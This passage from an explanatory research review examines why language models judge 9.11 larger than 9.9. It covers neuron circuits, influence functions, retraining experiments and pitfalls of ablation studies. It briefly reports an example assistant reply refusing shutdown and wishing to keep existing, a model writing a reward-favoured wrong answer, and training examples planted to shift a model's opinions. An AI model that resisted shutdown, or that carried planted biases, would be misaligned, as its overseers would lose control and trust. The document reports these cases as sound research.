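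Neurons may be good enough for such a circuit, without a transcoder. On their verb-agreement task, Arora and colleagues found that using each neuron's own activation gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Some earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, and many researchers had assumed that raw neurons were too tangled to give small circuits.

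Changing the attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps between two inputs, which took ten backward passes through the model in this study. The replacement, RelP, uses one. It holds the attention weights, the normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinear function fixed, then multiplies activation by gradient.

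RelP also needs a correction for neurons in models such as Llama, because each activation is a product. With part of the function held at s, the activation is

a = s × p × q,

where p and q are the two weighted sums that the neuron computes from its input. If s = 0.88, p = 2 and q = 3, then a = 5.28. Gradient times value gives 5.28 for p and another 5.28 for q, so the total credit is twice the activation. RelP halves both, and the credit adds up again.

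With this method, the 200 or so neurons behind verb agreement scored nearly perfectly on both measures, which made the neuron circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. This result covers short template sentences about grammar. On a separate benchmark of five tasks, including arithmetic, RelP matched the best existing method on average.

### The same neurons for sums, months and code

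Several 2026 studies examine how far different tasks share arithmetic neurons. If a model processes dates and decimals with the same neurons, interference between the two is more plausible.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months as points on a circle, but it answers by adding rather than by moving around the circle. It treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February.

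To show this, Feucht and colleagues searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry the result, and copied only those from one prompt to another. When they copied them from a months question into a plain addition, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. For example, copying from "six months after August" would make it give 14 or 114. Copying from an addition into a months question produced the corresponding month about as often as the model normally answers months questions correctly.

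*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* re-examines the 28 neurons that most of the addition in layer 18 depends on. Zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in the layer lowers addition accuracy only from 95% to 86%. The neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are also among these 28, except for one hours neuron. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group helps determine the sum at that scale. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gives more probability to the numbers just above and below the correct sum.

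Feucht and colleagues also traced the model's frequent errors on long intervals, such as twenty months after October, to a step after the addition. When they moved the internal result from these failed questions into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. It had worked out 10 + 20 = 30, for example, but then failed to convert 30 into June.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in different formats. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications written as Python code, but 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. For each format and operation, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on 100 problems that the model solved, then took the neurons that appeared in the lists for all three formats.

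The model solved some problems in one format but got them wrong in another. For these problems, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token, corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. About 50 neurons per layer were enough for addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

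Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its activations. That is probably right for the later layers, but it doesn't locate the original fault. They copied neuron activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer in most cases from layer 19, so the copied activations already contained much of the answer. Something earlier must have given the neurons different inputs in the failed run. Naganna and colleagues cite work on a set of attention heads that delivers the numbers in simple prompts but not in word problems or code.

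Sandoval got gibberish when he copied whole layers, and concluded that prompt formats use incompatible representations. Naganna and colleagues weakened that conclusion by lining up the final tokens, copying only selected neurons and getting correct sums. They used base models and tested arithmetic rather than comparison, but misaligned tokens now look like the better explanation for Sandoval's gibberish.

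The rules that neurons matched were less stable across formats than the set of neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. This is a strict standard, because a neuron can match several types. The overlap between any two formats averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other results suggest that arithmetic and language use separate circuits. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models, using 500 pairs of prompts per task. They kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest attribution and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Arithmetic circuits mostly could not perform purely linguistic tasks, nor could linguistic circuits perform arithmetic. The circuits depended more on the task than on what the prompt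 looked like. Sums in digits and sums in words used similar circuits, but calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and spelling it out in words used different ones.

This separation makes interference from purely religious language less likely. The study provides little evidence about neurons that represent numbered positions, since none of the ten tasks involves verses, dates or comparing numbers. Kisako and colleagues also warn that two circuits with little overlap may still depend on a few important shared connections.

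### What this suggests about decimals

None of these experiments traced a comparison between two decimals, so applying the addition studies to 9.11 is inference. They tested arithmetic on whole numbers, where the answer is usually a single token, whereas 9.11 takes several. Feucht and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of how models decide whether one number is greater than another, one of them on GPT-2. A comparison circuit of that kind would be the natural place to start tracing the 9.11 error.

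These circuit studies give a strong reason to distrust neuron labels about dates. Arora and colleagues used the same labels as Monitor, and several neurons that help with ordinary addition have labels about the calendar. A neuron that matters when the sum ends in 7 is labeled as detecting years in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. Neurons for sums ending in 3 and 9 have labels about dates or days of the week. One for sums with a 6 in the tens place has a label about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president from 1963 to 1969.

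These labels make sense if years are among the most common numbers in the passages used to generate the descriptions. A neuron that promotes numbers ending in 7 would often be active around years such as 2017, so the describing model would label it a year neuron. A search for "dates" can therefore return neurons that handle numbers generally.

The same could be true of verse neurons, but there is less evidence. None of the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list has a description that appears to be about the Bible, but the list prints only the beginning of each one. They were also looking for neurons that help with addition, so they could have missed neurons that only help compare numbers.

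Two tasks can share neurons without interfering with each other. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of a months question into an addition, the model never became more likely to answer with a month. The shared neurons had passed on a plain number with no calendar information. For dates to interfere with decimals, the shared neurons would also have to pass on something specific to dates.

A simpler possibility is that the model has one mechanism for comparing whole numbers and uses it for dates, verses, versions and quantities, since eleven comes after nine in all of them. The error would then occur whenever the model applied this mechanism to the digits after a decimal point, even if the computation involved no dates or verses. Switching off "Bible-verse" neurons could still help, because some of them might belong to the general mechanism.

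Researchers could test this by asking the model whether 9 or 11 is larger, with and without the 500 neurons that Meng and colleagues switched off. The model would probably answer 11 both times, so they would need to measure the difference between the two answers' logits. If switching off the neurons reduced 11's lead about as much as it did in the decimal question, the neurons would be part of ordinary whole-number comparison, and their biblical label would be incidental. If the lead stayed the same while the decimal answer changed, the neurons would be doing something more specific to numbers with a mark between them, which would strengthen the Bible-verse diagnosis.

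## Tracing a wrong answer to training data

Even if a group of neurons both responds to Bible verse references and pushes the model towards 9.11, we don't know that Bible text caused the error. Training on software release notes might have made the neurons favour 11 over 9 after a point, and they might respond to verse references only because these look like version numbers.

Researchers can connect an answer to training text by counting how often relevant text occurs, estimating each document's influence, searching for matching passages, or retraining the model on changed data. Only retraining directly tests whether the data caused the answer, but it takes far more compute than the other methods.

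### Counting how often numbers occur

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models do better arithmetic with numbers that are more common in their training text. They used three models from the research group EleutherAI, which had also released the training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted the whole numbers in it and calculated a performance gap for each task:

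gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

Given two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 36% of multiplications right, with a gap of 78 percentage points, and 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers in the test occurred millions of times in the Pile. The gap disappeared only when the task was very easy, such as converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end.

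Razeghi and colleagues explicitly say they are not making a causal claim. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text and easy to multiply, so a model could do better on common numbers for reasons other than their frequency. They cite two earlier controlled studies that varied the training data, and in both, frequency affected whether a model memorized a fact or a grammatical rule. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), a later test summarized by Ni, changing only the numbers in a maths problem could reduce accuracy significantly. This shows that a model's success depends on the particular numbers, but not that their frequency is the reason.

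A frequency test for decimals would need a different count, because Razeghi and colleagues counted only whole numbers with spaces around them. Researchers would have to count 9.11, 9:11 and 9/11 separately and find out which count best predicts the pairs a model gets wrong. Bible verse numbers seem to predict the errors poorly, because Llama failed on 9.8 versus 9.11 but got 8.7 versus 8.12 right, and nearly every chapter with a verse 11 also has a verse 12. However, sermons might quote some verses far more than others, and the date 9/11 could be much more common than other dates because of the September 11 attacks. Meta has not released Llama 3's training text, so researchers would have to count in another collection and assume that it is similar.

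### Estimating the influence of one document

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how an answer would change if researchers removed one document from the training data and retrained the model. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Let L(x, θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts document x. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Now give one document x a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

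(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ).

Let f be the quantity we want to explain, such as the wrong token's lead, z_11 − z_9. The influence of x is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero:

influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

The gradient ∇L shows how the document's loss changes with each parameter, and training on the document moves the parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves, and so how much a change in the parameters would raise that loss. The gradient ∇f shows how the wrong token's lead changes with each parameter.

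Suppose a model has a single parameter, and raising it by one unit lowers the document's loss by 0.5 and raises f by 3. If the curvature is 2, the influence is −3 × (1/2) × (−0.5) = 0.75. This is positive, so giving the document more weight makes the wrong answer more likely. With a curvature of 20, the influence would be only 0.075. Adding one copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N, so it has very little effect in a large collection.

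For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to analyse models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest model anyone had analysed with influence functions had 300 million.

The researchers found that the training documents that most influenced a reply changed with the size of the model. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to keep existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with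 its crew to stay. By analogy, a small model's answer to the decimal question might depend on texts that contain "9.11", and a large model's on texts about putting numbered things in order.

Grosse and colleagues also found that a document's influence drops almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the query. Text with numbered parts usually mentions 9.9 before 9.11. If such text causes the error, its influence might be much weaker on questions that name 9.11 first, which is another reason to test both orders.

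### What influences a reasoned answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It scored 5 million training documents against 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions for each model. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

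The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the data found the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500.

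The most influential documents for the maths questions often showed how to do the calculation. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, although some of this overlap came from the way the models laid out their reasoning.

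If models learn to compare decimals in a similar way, the documents behind the 9.11 error would show how to compare or sort things, as code that sorts version numbers does. A Bible contains thousands of numbered verses, but its text seldom compares verse numbers. This is only weak evidence against the Bible-verse account, because Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and none of their questions had a fraction as the answer. Their scores also cover complete written solutions, whereas models most often make the decimal error when they answer immediately.

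### How far to trust the scores

In the same study, Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data according to their influence scores and retraining the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports using the scores to find groups of relevant documents, at least in fine-tuning, where the data set is small enough for repeated training.

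The scores are less reliable for a single document. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same example can seem critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. The paper proposes estimating influence with a statistical test that accounts for this randomness. In the instruction-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected examples planted to change the model's opinions. Planted examples are easier to find than the scattered texts that might affect a decimal comparison.

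The formula also rests on assumptions that real training violates. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that developers rarely train models until the loss stops falling, and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, where H has no useful inverse. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly, and describe their scores as estimates of a smaller adjustment that keeps the model near its current parameters. They expect such estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits. If verse references helped build the model's number-comparison circuit early in training, a score calculated from the finished model might not show it.

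Both large studies calculated influence only through the MLP layers, which is a problem if Sandoval is right that attention plays a part in the error. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score of the influence estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper calls the loss small and says that attention contributes only 14.5% of the total influence. That percentage equals the relative drop in the score, so it is probably not a separate measurement. An average over many texts also can't show how much attention matters for a particular error.

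Both studies also ignored fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B this may not matter much, because Sandoval found the error in the model before instruction tuning too. It would matter for the small Gemma models, where tuning removed most of the error.

The most serious difficulty for the Bible-verse account is redundancy. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a 67-million-parameter model learns grammar, checked its influence scores by retraining the model. It reports that the scores don't predict how large an effect retraining will have. They can also miss a group of texts when the model changes only if the whole group is removed. The Bible is an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and translations of it, so removing one copy would change almost nothing.

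Scores for individual texts can add up to far less than the texts' combined effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that n copies of a text raise the wrong token's lead by 0.5 × ln(1 + n), so that each additional copy adds less than the one before. With 1,000 copies, the total effect is 3.45. Removing one copy lowers the lead by only 0.0005, and 1,000 such scores add up to 0.5, about a seventh of the true effect. Low scores for individual Bible passages would therefore not rule out a large effect from the Bible as a whole.

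Developers can apply these methods to their own complete training data, which outsiders usually can't see. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a simpler, first-order version to find out why the model so often expresses uncertainty about whether it has experiences. The search frequently returned training data about this uncertainty. A similar search for the decimal question would at least show whether the top-ranked documents are about scripture, software or arithmetic.

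### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It can show that a model's sentence, or part of it, appeared in a particular document.

But a document can match the answer without having influenced it, as with the arithmetic results that Ruis and colleagues found outside their top 500 documents. An influential document can also share hardly any text with the answer, as with a JavaScript function for calculating a slope and a worked answer about two specific points. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that this problem grows with model size, because the texts that most influence larger models share fewer words with the output.

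For the decimal error, the output is too short for a text search to be useful. The string "9.11" would match version numbers, prices, section headings and news about the September 11 attacks, and the matches would not show which of these affected the comparison. A longer output such as "9.11 is larger than 9.9" would be more informative, but in data collected after July 2024 it would also match articles about the error. Text matching could be more useful when a model gives a reason for its answer. If the model compares the decimals to software releases, for instance, the search might find the source of that explanation, though not necessarily the source of the answer.

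### A wrong answer that training rewarded

In one recent case, researchers could check the training record itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In the card's example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly gets from −S/2 = −12 to S = 24, but then repeatedly writes 48, at one point adding "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final solution derives 24 again but gives the area as 48.

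This happened during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The problem's answer key was wrong, so the model had received more reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. Anthropic says it often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys.

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the output "48" to a "say 48" feature, which was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. Its description included "the standard answer is 48". If both readings are right, the model had the wrong answer available before it calculated anything, and the correct calculation did not replace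 it.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the Bible-verse account because the suspected cause is one identifiable label, which favours the exact number the model keeps writing. Anthropic does not report the direct test, which would be to correct the label and repeat the training, and it publishes the internal analysis of only one transcript. A simple check would be to change the lengths in the triangle problem so that the answer is, say, 30. A model that had memorized 48 for this problem might still write 48, or it might answer correctly because it no longer recognized the problem. If it wrote 60, it would be doubling the area by mistake, and memorization would be a poor explanation.

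In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that incorrect answer keys didn't account for every case of thrashing, and it now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause it. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the card's examples, the model kept writing 81.0 mW after working out that the answer was 405 or 810 mW. In another case, it tried to type the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but produced "UseFieldNameByDefault". A variable name in the middle of a program normally has no answer key of its own. A wrong label is still a good explanation for the triangle, but thrashing alone doesn't establish that a label was wrong.

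The decimal error probably has a less specific source than the triangle error. Llama fails on more than one pair of decimals, and other models fail on different ones, so a single memorized answer can't explain all of these failures. Writing out the steps often corrects the decimal comparison, but in the triangle problem the model worked out the right answer several times and still wrote the wrong one.

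### Changing the data and training again

Researchers can retrain a model without the suspected text and see whether the error disappears, or add the text to data that lack it and see whether the error appears. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used the second approach. It trained small models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. It could attribute the improvements to the sequences because it chose the training data itself.

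Comparing existing models takes less compute but gives much weaker evidence. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) compares Borealis 2 with Gemma 4, the model it was built from, to see which more often gives outdated figures from Norwegian law. The two differ in both continued pretraining and fine-tuning, and each comes from a single training run. According to the study, its design therefore can't isolate the effect of newspaper text or any other part of the training. Comparing Llama with Gemma or Mistral to explain the decimal error has the same problem.

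Another shortcut is to fine-tune an existing model on Bible text and check whether it makes the decimal error more often. If it does, such text can make the error more common, but the original model may have learned the error from something else.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a retraining test of the 9.11 error. Such a test would need training text that researchers can inspect, such as the Pile or the data behind the OLMo models, and a model small enough to train several times. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would therefore take about 1/1,200 of the compute used for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

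The main difficulty is that several notations put 11 after 9. If verse references and version numbers can each produce the error on their own, removing only the Bible from the training data would not change the answer, even though the Bible had contributed to it. Researchers could separate these causes by training on four versions of the data: one with both verse references and the other notations (such as software versions, dates and numbered sections), one with only verse references, one with only the other notations, and one with neither.

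| Numbered notation in the training data | Only verse references cause the error | Either kind of notation is enough | Only other notations cause the error | The model reads decimal digits as whole numbers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verses and others | error | error | error | error |
| Verses only | error | error | no error | error |
| Others only | no error | error | error | error |
| Neither | no error | no error | no error | error |

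The last column includes Ni's tokenization account.

Deleting Bibles would not remove every verse reference, because many other texts cite verses. Some publishers write the references with a full stop, as in John 3.16, which makes them look even more like decimals. Deleting all this text would remove a great deal of religious language. A cleaner method is to keep the passages and write the references in words, as in "John, chapter three, verse sixteen". Software versions and section numbers could be rewritten the same way. The four data sets would then contain nearly the same text and the same number of ordinary decimals, so a model trained on any of them would have the same chance to learn how decimals work.

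An automatic filter will miss some references, and if it misses many, the model may still make the error because the removal was incomplete. A stricter filter will miss fewer but will also alter some real decimals. The researchers should check a random sample by hand and report how many references remain.

Researchers should first train one model on the unaltered data and confirm that it makes the error. A small model might simply guess, or always choose the second number, which would leave nothing to explain. The model should also be able to tell that 11 is larger than 9 and to compare decimals of equal length. If a model with 1 billion parameters can't do this, the experiment needs a larger one.

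The main measurement for each model would be the wrong token's lead, z_11 − z_9, or the equivalent for other pairs. The questions should include the same controls as a test of an existing model, such as presenting the numbers in both orders, asking for the smaller number, using pairs that can't be dates or verses, and using more than one prompt format.

Each version of the data needs several training runs with different random choices, because Panda and colleagues' finding about individual examples could also apply to the whole comparison. Suppose the wrong token's average lead varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. With three runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.3 × √(2/3), or about 0.24. A fall of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 1.0 probably would not be. At the smaller size, 12 runs (three for each of four versions)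 would use about 1% of the computing used to pretrain Llama-3.1-8B.

The clearest evidence against the Bible-verse account would be "verses only" models that compare decimals correctly while "others only" models make the error. In that case, the other notations would be enough to cause the error and verse references would not. If all four versions made the error equally often, none of these notations would be necessary. The account would remain plausible if the error appeared with verse references and disappeared without them. The result could also be mixed, with verse references raising the wrong token's lead a little and software versions raising it much more.

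These results would apply directly only to the models in the experiment. There is some reason to extend them to Llama, because a 2025 study cited in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found that training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways. But Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on more abstractly related text, which is a reason for caution.

Researchers could also use the retrained models to test the neuron labels directly. They would find the neurons that push each model towards the wrong answer and describe them with Choi and colleagues' method. A model trained without verse references might still have neurons that favour 9.11 and respond to software versions. If those neurons also activated on "John 3:16", someone who looked only at their strongest responses to web text could label them Bible-verse neurons, even though the model had never seen a verse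 reference in training.

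## What a successful repair proves about the cause

The Bible-verse diagnosis depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Certain neurons are active when the model compares 9.8 with 9.11.
2. Switching them off makes the model answer correctly.
3. Those neurons represent Bible verses.

The conclusion is that the model chose 9.11 because it treated the numbers as verses. This could be false even if all three premises are true, because the neurons might represent verses in most text but affect this comparison for another reason, such as a general preference for longer answers. Each premise is also harder to establish than it looks, for reasons that apply to any diagnosis researchers make by switching units off.

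### Neurons that are always active

Some neurons are strongly active on almost any prompt. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for such neurons with four unrelated prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They call the ones that the model can't work without keystone neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, and other sets of four prompts gave nearly the same 90. (They use "neuron" more broadly than most researchers, to include single channels in the attention heads.)

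Keystone neurons are presumably active on the decimal question too, but that wouldn't help explain the wrong answer. It would be more informative to find neurons that push harder towards the wrong number on the pairs the model gets wrong. Llama failed on 9.8 and 9.11 but not on 8.7 and 8.12. If the verse neurons favoured the longer number equally in both questions, they would contribute to the error, but something else would have to explain why Llama got only the first question wrong.

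### What "off" means

To switch a neuron off, researchers have to replace its activation with another number. The obvious choice, zero, may be far from any activation the neuron has on the questions being studied.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to measure how far an ablation departs from normal. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on the other, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation on the first prompt with a value v gives a dose of

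λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other prompt. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2. The midpoint is 2.5 and the contrast is −1, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. This inserts the opposite signal at five times its natural strength instead of removing the signal. If the activations were 1 and −1, the midpoint would be zero, so setting the neuron to zero would remove the signal exactly.

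Meng and colleagues set the verse neurons to zero, but we don't know how strong an intervention this was for each neuron. To find out, researchers could ask the model which of 8.7 and 8.12 is the larger number, and then which is the later section of a book. The numbers stay the same but the right answer changes, so comparing each neuron's activation on the two questions would show how strongly it distinguishes the two readings.

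Replacing an activation with an average usually disrupts the model less, but it can still produce a combination of activations that never occurs on ordinary text. Copying an activation from another prompt can do the same. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1, and one prompt gives them the values (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value into the second prompt produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

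Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it. But Grant and colleagues built small examples in which an unnatural activation triggers a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which then produces exactly the output the researchers expected. A repair could change a decimal answer from 9.11 to 9.8 in this way without showing anything about how the model arrived at 9.11.

When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' activations with their average over a whole response, accuracy on all four of their benchmarks fell to zero, just as it did when they set the activations to zero. The model evidently depends on these neurons having the right value at each token. Most neurons are far less sensitive, but researchers who report a repair should show that it works whether they replace activations with averages or with zeros.

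### When other components compensate

Switching off (ablating) one component changes the input to every component after it, and some of these may make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) uses a well-known example from GPT-2 Small, an early model. Given "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the model should continue with "Bob". A few attention heads promote "Bob", and when researchers switch them off, backup heads partly replace them. Ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

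Ahmad and colleagues argue that these later components don't begin to compensate only after the damage. In the intact model they already push against the earlier component, with a strength that depends on its signal, so weakening the signal weakens their opposition. If λ is the dose given to the earlier component, a later component's support for the right answer is approximately

E(λ) = own + γλ.

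When γ is negative, they call the later component a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model, the dose λ is 1 and the component's support E is −0.5, so it slightly opposes the right answer. Its support is 1 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 at a dose of −1. These values all lie on one straight line, though researchers who compared only the intact and ablated models might think the component had begun compensating for the ablation.

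The researchers tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then examined 81 later units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", and found that 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

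This is good evidence that much of the compensation on this task is present before any damage. It is weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, as they claim, because they tested mainly one task with a one-word answer and chose the units by vocabulary. The straight line also stopped fitting at doses beyond −1, and zeroing can easily go past that point.

Self-repair makes a failed ablation weak evidence about the cause of the decimal error. Even if the verse neurons favour 9.11, removing them could leave the answer unchanged, because other neurons that had favoured 9.8 now do so less. A successful repair corrects the answer despite any such compensation, so it is better evidence that the neurons affect the answer. The size of the improvement is still a poor measure of their own contribution.

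### Removing a cause or steering against it

Zeroing neurons can correct a model's answer even if those neurons didn't cause the error. Similarly, if a soft tyre pulls a car to the left, the driver can keep the car straight by holding the steering wheel to the right, although the steering didn't cause the pull.

Suppose a group of neurons adds 0.6 to the longer number's lead on every question about decimals, including the ones the model gets right. The rest of the model normally outweighs this. On one question, the prompt's format weakens the correct comparison, and the wrong token ends up ahead by 0.4. Setting the neurons to zero changes its lead to −0.2, which corrects the answer. Setting them to their average over decimal questions leaves the lead at 0.4 and the answer wrong, because they were already at that level. This question differed from the others in its format.

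Research on editing facts shows the gap between finding a cause and making a repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J-6B could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. They also edited the weights of a single MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

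On average, the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the default layer for editing, the correlation between how strongly a fact was located there and how well the edit worked was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

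An edit that writes in a new answer differs from an ablation, which is meant to remove something. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble their location method, the editing and location results were related, although the choice of layer still mattered much more. Even so, the study shows that researchers can change an answer at a place their location method doesn't pick out.

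Trying to induce the error as well as repair it helps to separate a cause from a correction. If verse neurons cause the error, copying their activations from a failing run into a correct run of the same question should make the model answer 9.11. Gradually raising their activations should also gradually increase the wrong token's lead.

### Choosing fair controls

A repair is more convincing if control neurons with similar activity and output size don't produce it. The keystone-neuron study shows why choosing the controls purely at random isn't enough. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of competition maths problems (MATH500).

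| Neurons set to zero | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% |
| Equal number, random | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| Equal number, random, all from one type of weight matrix | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% |
| Equal number, with the largest weights | 67.6% | 29.5% |
| 1,408 random neurons | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing random sets of neurons had so little effect that almost any deliberately chosen set would look special by comparison. Neurons with large weights are a stricter comparison, because zeroing them cut the maths score by 20 points. Zeroing the keystone neurons still did far more damage, so the size of their weights alone doesn't explain their importance.

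Ji and colleagues selected the keystone neurons for their activity, but none of these controls matches that activity. Zeroing a very active neuron generally changes the residual stream more than zeroing a nearly inactive one. A better control would be neurons that are as active as the keystone neurons, but on only one of the four kinds of prompt.

Small improvements also occur by chance. In the same study, zeroing 64 random neurons raised the MMLU score from 71.3% to 73.9%. The 21-point gain in the Bible-verse experiment is much larger, but a rise of 2 or 3 points on another test would mean little.

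Erramilli used more closely matched controls in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contained three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeated one of the letters. The model had to favour the colour paired with that letter. He chose eight attention heads that seemed to matter and matched each with a control head from the same layer that had a similar output size. He chose the controls without looking at how they affected the answer.

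On 256 new prompts, replacing the eight heads' outputs with averages reduced the right answer's lead by 3.454, while doing the same to the controls reduced it by 0.170. Using zeros instead of averages gave reductions of 4.080 and 0.528. Zeroing the controls had about three times the effect of averaging them, which suggests that zeros cause some general damage. Even then, zeroing the eight heads had about eight times the effect of zeroing the controls.

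### From a label to a role

A neuron's label can be accurate and still mislead about what the neuron does on a particular question. In the true-or-false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so all of them could fairly be called "truth neurons." But only one or two in each model reliably carried the verdict. Some of the rest had almost no effect, and others pushed against the right answer.

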